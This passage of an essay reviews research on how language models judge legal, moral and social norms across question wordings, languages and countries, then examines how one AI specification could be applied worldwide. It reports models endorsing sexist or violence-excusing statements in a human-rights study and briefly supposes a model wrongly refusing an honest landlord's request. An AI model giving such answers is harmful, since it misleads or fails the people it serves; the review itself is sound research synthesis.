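A model's verdict can also depend on the question's wording. American judges often ask how ordinary speakers would understand a legal text, and the federal judge Kevin Newsom consulted chatbots about whether "landscaping" includes installing an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues responded to such uses in *Prompting from the bench* (2026) by giving 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asking in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. For example, they changed "yes or no?" to "no or yes?", or asked whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered. The human answers came from 1,338 native English speakers in the United States.

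Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Changing the statement from "covered" to "not covered" shifted Llama-70B's share of verdicts in favour of coverage by 44 percentage points. When asked a plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

GPT-4 did best. It gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes (68). Once the researchers had chosen the best cut-off, its answers to the plain question predicted the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". But it made some striking errors. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17%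 of people favoured it.

People saw only one wording, so we can't tell from the study how often rewording would have changed their verdicts too. Some wordings, such as asking whether someone disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse many people. The researchers deliberately chose mostly models with little training beyond learning from text and following instructions, so commercial chatbots may do better.

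*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and partly track human judgments, but still sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers. In the experiments by Nunes and colleagues, a rule's letter and its purpose both affected the judgments of all four newer models under every set of instructions, though the instructions changed how much. Extra reasoning made little difference to most of the models they tested in 2026, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave the letter less weight at higher reasoning settings.

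Kruse (2026) found a more favourable result when GPT-4o simulated the 2,835 participants in Tobia's English-language study of the word "vehicle". The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the human ones. However, this test covers only one word, and Tobia's study is well known and was published in 2020, so GPT-4o may have learned from its results. Kruse proposes a chatbot with a fixed prompt, which would stop litigants from trying different wordings until they got the verdict they wanted, though someone would still have to choose the prompt's wording.

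### The missing countries

The studies that identify their lay participants' country all used participants from the United States. They can therefore show that a model resembles Americans, but not that it resembles Americans more than it resembles Brazilians or Indians.

Suitable data for that comparison already exist. Hannikainen and colleagues asked people in eleven countries what can count as law, and later asked people in fifteen countries whether someone had broken a rule. No published study appears to have compared models' answers with either set of responses. Studies of values and, less clearly, of everyday norms suggest that models' judgments lean Western, but this remains untested for legal classification.

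The closest multi-country work again concerns values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with surveys of people's values. The model's answers varied with the language, but this variation did not preserve the moral differences between countries. *CrossLex* (2026) tests models on Chinese, Californian and German legal rules. Leading models were nearly perfect at comparing the three systems but made substantial errors when they had to match each conclusion to the right system. The benchmark measures knowledge of legal doctrine, so a perfect score would not mean that a model judged cases as lay people in China or Germany do.

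A model may match lay people better in some countries than in others. In the time-pressure experiment, Claude 3 Opus judged that someone had broken the rule in at least 89% of cases that violated only its letter, and in at most 24% of cases that violated only its purpose. In the eleven-country survey that Almeida's thesis describes, Germans and Poles also leaned towards the letter, but Dutch and Spanish participants leaned towards the purpose. Claude 3 Opus may therefore have judged more like Poles than like Spaniards. This is only a guess, because the stories differed and Gemini Pro 1.5 leaned towards the letter much less strongly. To find out, researchers would need to give the same stories to models and to people in each country, and compare how much letter and purpose affect their judgments.

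## Can a model say how a named society would judge?

A user or developer can name a society instead of relying on a model's default judgments. For example, they might ask whether people in Poland would say that a guest in brand-new shoes had broken the rule against shoes indoors. The answer is a country-prompted estimate. Researchers have checked these estimates, as they have default judgments, mainly against surveys of values and everyday behaviour.

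### Two kinds of error

Suppose people in three invented societies rate how appropriate an act is on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The table shows their average ratings, a model's estimates, and two other sets of estimates that a model might have given.

| | Society K | Society L | Society M | Compression | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | | |
| Model's estimates | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
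| Small spread, right order | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Full spread, wrong order | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1 | −1 |

The model's estimates correctly show that people in all three societies find the act acceptable. But the estimates are only a fifth as far apart as the survey ratings (a compression of 0.2), and they put the societies in reverse order, which the correlation across societies shows. The last two rows show that a model can make either error without the other.

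These errors matter most in borderline cases. Suppose every number for another act is 1.5 points lower, so that people rate it 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the model estimates −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The estimates would then wrongly imply that people in K disapprove of the act and people in M approve.

### Estimates for 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues compared their four models' estimates for 90 societies with people's ratings of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. For each combination, they calculated the compression and the correlation across societies, then averaged the results. For each society, they also calculated how well each model's estimates matched people's ratings across the combinations.

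| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models ranked acts well by how acceptable a given society finds them. They were much worse at ranking societies by how much they accept a given act, and the differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. Chance variation explains little of this. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for it, the predicted differences rose only to between 0.47 and 0.54 times the size of the survey's, and the correlation between predicted and surveyed acceptance across societies rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

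The models understated the differences between societies, but not simply by avoiding extreme numbers, because they exaggerated the differences between acts. Within a society, they spread their ratings of different acts 33–58% more widely than people did. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models had too little information about particular societies or had more than the prompt brought out.

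Changing the prompt made little difference. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 whether the researchers asked for the average survey answer, asked directly how appropriate the act was in the named society, or used a scale from 0 to 100. Since most survey participants were students, the researchers also asked GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings, but this raised the correlation across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30.

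Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models. All four did better on behaviours that survey participants considered vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about each behaviour.

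Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. A travel guide is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper on a bus. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models may also estimate poorly whether people in a country judge by a rule's letter or its purpose, because few people write about that either.

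The models also struggled to identify how a society's standards had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier in 26 societies, and compared the results with an older survey. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46–52% of the combinations. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%.

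Models have similar problems estimating broader moral values. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with a survey of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East. The project's paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT models especially overestimated how much people value care, and underestimated how much they value purity.

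Models do best on vulgar behaviour, which is closely linked to purity. This is possible even if they underestimate how much people everywhere value purity, because they can still predict which societies value it more than others.

### Are the estimates worse for poorer countries?

The models' errors were smaller for societies that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Eriksson and colleagues removed any overall difference in strictness between a model's estimates and people's ratings. The correlation between the remaining error and the index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 across models.

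Most of this pattern can be explained without assuming that models have better information about rich countries. People in more developed societies gave ratings that varied more from one act to another, and their norms tended to be closer to the worldwide average. Both features were associated with smaller prediction errors. Because the models' ratings vary widely between acts for every society, they would fit societies where people's ratings also vary widely, even without better information about those societies.

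When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for the two features, the association with development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15, on the same scale as the original correlations. They could not fully separate the causes because development was closely correlated (0.71) with the spread of a society's ratings.

Another of their analyses also counts against the idea that models are simply better at predicting Western judgments. It measured how well the models reproduced each society's departures from the worldwide average, with 1 meaning they reproduced them fully. GPT-5 scored 0.38 for Asian societies and 0.25 for Western ones, and the other three models also did best on Asia. The uncertainty ranges often overlapped, so this is not firm evidence that models are more accurate about Asian norms, but it does show that which societies models get right depends on how accuracy is measured.

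### Why other studies report much higher correlations

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) report a far better result than Eriksson and colleagues do. They asked 20 models about the 19 moral topics in the World Values Survey for each of 55 countries. They prompted each model to recall the country's norms, reason step by step, and then give a score from −1 to 1. Claude 3 Opus's scores correlated with the survey at 0.90 and GPT-4o's at 0.89.

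These figures are correlations across all 1,045 pairs of country and topic. Such a correlation can be high even when a model can't predict how countries differ, because ratings vary so much between topics. To see how, suppose people in the three invented societies also rate a second, less acceptable act.

| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act, survey | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| First act, model | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
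| Second act, survey | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Second act, model | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The model ranks the societies in reverse order for both acts, so the correlation is −1 for each. But the correlation across all six pairs of numbers is 0.95, because the model correctly rates the first act as much more acceptable than the second.

People almost everywhere consider terrorism worse than divorce, so a model can predict that judgment without information about particular countries. Eriksson and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 within a society but at most 0.33 across societies. Mohammadi and colleagues do not report correlations across countries for each topic, so their figure of 0.90 does not show how well a model can predict differences between countries.

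Mohammadi and colleagues report a regional gap, with an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Part of this gap may be statistical. Where people condemn nearly everything on the list, their ratings vary less across topics, so errors of the same size produce a lower correlation. They also counted "don't know" and refusals as 0, the middle of the scale, which could distort the averages of countries where many people declined to answer.

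Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models descriptions of people who had taken part in the European Social Survey in 30 countries, and asked the models to answer 42 of its questions as those people. For the better model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between its answers and the participants' was 0.82 with all the questions pooled. When the correlation was calculated across countries for each question separately, the median was 0.44.

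Most of the improvement came from naming the country. When the description gave only a person's age and gender, the median correlation across countries was −0.03, and adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Details such as income and politics did not consistently help, and some made the result worse. The model's country averages were also only 22–28% as spread out as the real ones.

Wang then estimated each country's answers without a language model, by averaging the answers of its regional neighbours. These estimates ranked the countries about as well as the model's did and were much closer to the actual levels, with a typical error of 0.056 instead of 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who lacks survey data for one country may therefore do better to use surveys from the countries around it than to ask a model. Larger models might beat this method, but Wang did not test any.

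The model's answers barely distinguished between people in the same country, with a median correlation of under 0.03 with what those people had said. A simple statistical model given five facts about each person reached 0.21. So naming a person's age, income and politics as well as their country did not produce good estimates for groups within that country. This is a problem when judgments depend more on class than on country, as they did among the adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed in Brazil and the United States.

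Wang also found one reason a model may put countries in reverse order. On some questions, such as whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, a low number means agreement. The prompt usually gave only the range of numbers, and the model apparently read the scale backwards, so its correlation across countries on that question was −0.82. When Wang tested 22 of the questions with the ends of the scale labelled in words, naming the country no longer made the order worse on those where a low number means agreement. Misreading the scale in this way cannot explain Eriksson and colleagues' results, because their prompt said what both ends meant.

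### Does it help to ask in the local language?

Most of these prompts were in English, and a model might describe Turkish norms more accurately when prompted in Turkish. Eriksson and colleagues tested this for 16 societies with 30 of their combinations, using the survey's own translations. The prompts still named the society.

The gains were modest. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Compression improved more, from 0.41–0.47 in English to 0.58–0.82 in the local languages.

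Larger differences between a model's answers for different societies are an improvement only if they match the real differences. To check, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. For GPT-5.4, compression was 0.36 in English and 0.75 when the prompts about each society were in its own language. But when the prompts about all four societies were in the same language, compression was on average no better than in English. The extra spread therefore came from changing the language between societies, perhaps because the model uses the rating scale differently in German and Turkish. The extra spread matched the real differences more closely in only two of the four models.

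Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clear test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Translation therefore cannot explain why their ratings differed, and a model cannot use the language to tell the two societies apart. It has to rely on information about each from its training. Eriksson and colleagues measured how much of the surveyed difference each model recovered, where 1 would be all of it and 0 none. The scores ran from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so no model recovered more than a tenth of the difference.

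The benefit of using the local language also varies by model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that matching the language to the country helped most with EuroLLM, a model trained mainly for European languages. The effect was more uniform across languages in Alibaba's Qwen. It also depended on how the researchers prompted the models.

The language of a request gives a model a hint about where the user is. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, put 20 requests for everyday advice to five open models in six languages, without mentioning any culture. They translated the answers into English and asked another model which culture each one reflected. It mostly picked a culture associated with the original language, such as Indian for Hindi. But answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers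 in English, so a user who switches language for a more local answer may get a worse one.

### The language a model reasons in

Models usually reason in the language of the prompt, so most studies cannot separate the effect of the prompt's language on a model's judgment from the effect of the reasoning language. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by giving nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and telling them to write out their reasoning in one language or the other. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

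The researchers used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 they adapted from a Chinese collection. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of narrators it blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average. Changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

Changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and for some models more, but these reversals partly cancelled out. Changing the reasoning language moved verdicts more consistently in one direction, usually towards leniency when the model reasoned in Chinese.

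The models seemed to become less severe but keep the same moral priorities. Li and colleagues scored each dilemma for features such as harm and loyalty, then ranked the features by how strongly they predicted blame. The ranking hardly changed between languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88).

Language may not be the only cause. The prompt told models to think as a native speaker of Chinese, which may have led them to role-play, and their reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English. Li and colleagues had no judgments of the same dilemmas from both Chinese and English speakers, so they could not tell whether greater leniency brought the models closer to Chinese opinion.

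### One story, fourteen languages

Compression may also occur when models answer in their own words. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into the languages of all 14 countries. For every story in every language, three people from that language's country wrote the moral. The researchers told seven models to write the moral as if they were native speakers from that country.

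Every model except two small ones produced morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The two small models' morals were also less like people's, so they probably varied more because the answers were weaker. Prompting in the local language made GPT-4o's morals vary even less and Gemini 2.5 Flash's vary more, but both still varied less than people's.

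The study is weaker evidence about culture than it first appears. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, morals written by two people from different countries scored 0.42 on average, and morals written by two people from the same country scored only 0.011 higher. Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals. One model answering 14 times will repeat itself more than 14 different people would, even if it represents their cultures accurately.

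Wu and Piper also showed people pairs of morals in their own language and asked them to choose one. Participants consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by other people, including people from their own country. A developer who asks local users whether a model's answers are good could therefore get strong approval for answers that leave out much of the local variety.

### Bribery and tax evasion in nine languages

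If languages reflect how well their speakers' institutions work, as Powdthavee suggests, models should judge bribery or tax evasion more leniently in the languages of countries with weaker institutions. For example, people may think tax evasion is less wrong where officials steal the revenue. The prompts did not name a country, so any difference in judgment would have to come from the language.

The first of Powdthavee's two studies, which collected 48,128 ratings from six models, found no support for this. Its cases about institutions all named the problem openly, and their ratings varied no more between languages than the ratings for private matters did.

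The second study added the cases that left the problem unstated. In the planned comparison, ratings varied more between languages for these cases than for those that named the problem, but the difference was not significant (one-sided p = 0.086). Only the unstated cases varied significantly more than private matters did, but that is poor evidence that they differ from the cases that named the problem.

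The link to institutions is also weak. Powdthavee tested whether models' judgments in two languages differed more when the countries' scores for corruption, rule of law and press freedom were further apart. For the unstated cases, the correlation was 0.16, which chance could easily have produced (p = 0.206). It rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033) without Chinese, but Powdthavee excluded Chinese only after seeing the results.

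One reason to treat Chinese separately is that models lean towards Western judgments in that language too. DeepSeek's model was also stricter than Western models about institutional cases in Chinese, but not about private matters, a pattern that could reflect censorship. Still, with only nine languages, removing one can change the result a great deal. The correlation was unstable even for cases that named the problem, at 0.38 in the first study and −0.28 in the second, neither of them significant.

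Powdthavee compared the models' judgments with ratings of countries' institutions rather than with the judgments of people who live there. Even a strong link would therefore show only that models excuse bribery more readily in some languages, not that speakers of those languages do.

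## What follows for one specification applied worldwide?

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write an advertisement describing a flat as "five minutes from the station". The drive takes five minutes, but the walk takes half an hour, and the landlord doesn't want to mention the car. The chatbot's developer has told it not to help people deceive others. Whether it should write the advertisement depends on whether the wording is deceptive, and people who know all the facts may disagree about that.

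Developers put instructions like this in a specification, the document where they state how a model should behave. They generally apply the same specification in every country where people use the model.

### Who decides what "deceptive" covers?

A developer can't list every deceptive statement in advance, so it writes the word "deceptive" in the specification, perhaps adds some examples, and trains the model to follow both. When a landlord makes a request unlike any of the examples, the model applies the word in whatever sense it picked up during training. If that sense leans towards Western judgments, as models' answers about values do, a landlord in Jakarta will get a Western reading of "deceptive", even though nobody at the developer chose it.

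OpenAI expects its models to handle such cases themselves. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its specification, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI added a default about social norms. A model that follows this default in the landlord's case still has to work out whether the relevant norms are those of the landlord, the people who will read the advertisement, or some wider public.

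Examples would help most if they were close to the boundary. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a swindler who empties a pensioner's bank account would teach a model that fraud is deceptive, but not how to handle the case of the flat.

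The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting "laws, social norms, and varying cultural perspectives" without taking a side. But the model should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. One example concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI approves of an answer that mentions both local trust in jirgas and criticism of them on human-rights grounds, and rejects one that says modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

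OpenAI also limits how far local versions of its consumer products, such as ChatGPT, can differ. It gives each instruction one of five levels of authority and does not let "localization" override anything above the lowest level, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the part of the Spec that sets this limit did not change in 2026.

The advice about euthanasia and jirgas covers how a model should talk about moral disagreement, not which sense of "deceptive" it should use when deciding whether to write the advertisement. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also told the model not to let a user's message "influence its interpretation of higher-level principles". This protects the model against people who try to argue it out of its rules, but it may also prevent a user who truthfully explains how people in their country understand a word from changing how the model reads a rule that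 contains it.

Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also says that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense. That works well for clear cases, but in borderline ones the normal sense may differ between countries, as it does for the Chinese and English words for "immoral".

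### A thousand people in 19 countries

A developer could ask the public how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an experiment with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. All of them had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

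Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, without reading the Model Spec. The prompts covered subjects where the best answer may be a matter of opinion. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared its rankings with theirs.

On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

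OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was also less willing to change instructions at higher levels of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

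The 80% figure doesn't rule out cultural differences, since it could result from 90% agreement among Americans and 75% among everyone else. People who don't read English did not take part, and they may be the most likely to understand a word like "deceptive" differently. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared. It lists disagreement among participants as a limitation and acknowledges that there are "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone".

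The comparison also depended on how GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec. OpenAI calls the document "inherently underspecified" and warns that another model might have ranked the answers differently. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it understood the instructions. OpenAI's own reviewers knew what the company had meant, but they could not have ranked hundreds of thousands of answers. The experiment therefore measured how well participants agreed with one model's interpretation of the Spec, which is the same problem as with the landlord's request.

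### How many people does each reading contradict?

Suppose the model has users in two countries, P and Q, with three times as many in Q. In P, 80% of users would call the advertisement for the flat deceptive, compared with 30% in Q. The developer can treat it as deceptive everywhere, nowhere, or only in P. The table shows the share of users who would disagree with each choice.

| The model treats the advertisement as | Contradicted in P | Contradicted in Q | Contradicted overall |
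|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive everywhere (P's majority view) | 20% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Not deceptive anywhere (overall majority view) | 80% | 30% | 42.5% |
| Deceptive in P only (separate national views) | 20% | 30% | 27.5% |

P has a quarter of the users and Q has three-quarters, so the first overall figure is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 70%, or 57.5%.

If the developer is based in P and tests the model mainly with people there, it may adopt P's reading without noticing that most of its users disagree. If it adopts the overall majority's reading instead, it contradicts fewer people but overrules four-fifths of the users in P. A developer that always follows the overall majority will overrule people in a small country whenever they disagree with a much larger one.

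Interpreting the specification separately for each country contradicts the fewest users, but it still contradicts the 27.5% who disagree with most people in their own country. A national interpretation that matched their views would contradict even more of their compatriots.

These figures weight all mistakes equally, but refusing to help an honest landlord does different harm from helping to mislead tenants. They also count only the model's users. The people who waste an afternoon viewing the flat may never have used the model, and some may have come from the other country.

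### One reading for everyone

Applying one reading of a specification worldwide makes a model easier to predict and check. Landlords, tenants and regulators can all learn what the model will do, and anyone can criticize the one public document. Few people could check a hundred national versions. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec as a public reference point that helps people understand, criticize and improve its approach.

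A single reading also treats people alike, so two landlords who make the same request get the same answer whichever side of a border they live on. The most serious argument for it concerns rights. If most people in a country thought a husband was entitled to beat his wife, a model that adopted their reading of "abuse" would fail the people who most needed it to apply the word as it is usually understood elsewhere.

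But a single reading always favours some people's judgments. In the example, landlords in P and Q get the same answer, which contradicts the judgment of either 80% of users in P or 70% of users in Q. People who already share the reading can also predict it more easily. A user in P who reads only that the model won't help with deception would reasonably expect it to refuse.

A single specification also does not guarantee consistent verdicts in practice, because models' verdicts can change with the language of a prompt or the wording of a question. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the Spec describes intended behaviour and that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully match it.

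The argument from rights is strong for domestic violence but helps little with the advertisement for the flat, because no human-rights treaty settles whether an advertiser must give distances on foot. The argument may therefore justify a fixed reading of some words, but not of all.

### Do less Western models violate human rights more often?

If local readings often conflicted with human rights, developers would have a strong reason to limit them. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether models that answer less like people in WEIRD countries give more answers that violate human rights.

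Researchers put questions from the World Values Survey to five models, all now old. Three models then judged whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of a regional charter. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three classified it as one.

The second column of the table shows how strongly each model's answers leaned towards Western countries, where 0 means no lean. The other columns show the percentage of answers that violated each document.

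| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. These figures match the gaps of 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points between those models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. The researchers infer that greater cultural variety in models raises the risk of discriminatory answers.

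The comparison with GPT-3.5 supports that conclusion much less. GPT-3.5 leaned towards Western countries more than GPT-4 did, yet it violated the Universal Declaration almost exactly as often as Qwen. BLOOM violated the Universal Declaration 1.7 points more often than GPT-3.5, but violated all three regional documents less often.

GPT-4 may have done best for reasons unrelated to culture, such as being more capable or having had more training to avoid harmful answers. The original release of BLOOM was trained only on text, and models of that kind often answer multiple-choice questions nearly at random. This could make BLOOM look less Western and also lead it to agree with sexist statements. The study included only five models, too few to separate these explanations.

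Some of the violations are also doubtful. One question was how often opposition candidates "are prevented from running" in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But someone who says that a government keeps its opponents off the ballot is reporting an abuse, not approving of it. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so each helped to judge its own answers.

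Two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand to check the model judges, and they agreed on 88%. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours is a rights violation or a personal preference. The judges matched the final classification 91% of the time, and most of their errors were on answers the researchers had also disagreed about. "Violates human rights" therefore has borderline cases too, and a developer who adds the phrase to a specification leaves the model to decide them.

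Some answers do show a conflict between local opinion and rights. Llama-3 and BLOOM gave answers agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man", a view more common in less WEIRD countries. In New Zealand, 91% of people said a man is "never" justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that adopted the majority view in every country would sometimes excuse violence.

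A model with a Western lean can still give such answers. GPT-3.5 produced responses agreeing that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility and that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human-rights principles into the rules a model learns from, a method known as Constitutional AI, but they expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

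### A fixed core with local latitude

A developer could require some words to be interpreted the same way everywhere and let the interpretation of others vary by place. The European Court of Human Rights has worked this way for decades. In 1976 it considered the case of Richard Handyside, who had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. English courts had convicted him of obscenity, although people in much of Europe could buy the book freely.

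The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary to protect morals. The Court found no "uniform European conception of morals", held that national authorities were better placed than international judges to decide what their own societies needed, and ruled against Handyside. Lawyers call the latitude the Court gives national authorities the "margin of appreciation".

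The Court allows no margin on torture, and usually allows a narrower one where European countries broadly agree or where a restriction affects an intimate part of someone's life. In 1981, for example, it ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men. It accepted that many people there sincerely opposed reform, but did not think their opposition justified criminal penalties.

Under this approach, "torture" and "fraud" could have the same meaning for a model everywhere, while the meaning of "vulgar" or "misleading advertisement" varied by country. This would preserve protections that should not depend on local opinion, without imposing one country's judgments about station distances on everyone else. OpenAI's instructions already partly resemble this, because they distinguish questions about slavery from questions about euthanasia.

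But the people who set and review local readings in Europe have authority that a developer lacks. National parliaments and courts decide what their country's law requires, and voters can replace the parliaments. People who think the result violates their rights can take the country to an independent court. A developer that wrote the local readings and heard complaints about them would be judging its own decisions.

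Several other groups could set local readings, but each has drawbacks:

- **Governments** have legal authority, but some would count criticism of themselves as "harmful". OpenAI's exception for legal compliance already gives them some influence.
- **Survey participants** can show what most people think, but they don't hear objections or have to defend the result.
- **Panels of residents** can discuss difficult cases, but whoever chooses the members can influence the outcome.
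- **The developer's local staff** know the language and the product, but are probably more educated and better off than most of the country.

Combining these may work better than using any one alone. For instance, residents could propose an interpretation after seeing survey results, and an outside body could hear complaints.

Local latitude can also harm minorities. In Q, 30% of users disagree with the national reading of the advertisement. If they come from every part of society and disagree with the majority only about this case, they may be in the majority on the next one. The harm is more serious if they all belong to one region, class or religion.

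Suppose a third of Q's users belong to a minority group, and 70% of that group consider the advertisement deceptive, compared with 10% of everyone else. The national figure is still 30%, but Q's national reading contradicts 70% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. If the groups differ in the same way about many words, the model's answers will repeatedly contradict the same people's judgments. The class gap among the adults in Haidt and colleagues' interviews suggests that such divisions are realistic.

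In 1999 the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti made a related criticism of the European Court, arguing that judges should not defer to national authorities when a majority's interests conflict with a minority's, because the minority may be unable to protect itself through national politics. By the same reasoning, a developer would need to check how a local reading affects particular groups before adopting it, and give people a way to challenge the reading, as the man who brought the case from Northern Ireland could challenge the law.

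### Readings set by the user or the situation

Rather than choose a reading for a whole country, a developer could let it depend on the person or the conversation. Researchers who want models to serve people with different values call their goal pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it, which would affect the landlord's request in different ways:

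- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable views. It tells the landlord that some readers will assume the five minutes are on foot and feel misled, while others won't mind.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. The landlord, or the company that runs the letting website, tells it which standard to apply.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives different answers as often as people in a given population do. If 30% of people consider the advertisement deceptive, it says so 30% of the time.

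This approach is attractive mainly because people know their own circumstances. A landlord may be advertising in a suburb where everyone drives, and a website's owner may know its customers' expectations. Users can also state views that most people in their country reject, so this approach could reduce the 27.5% who disagree with a national reading. OpenAI already gives developers a lot of freedom here. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so.

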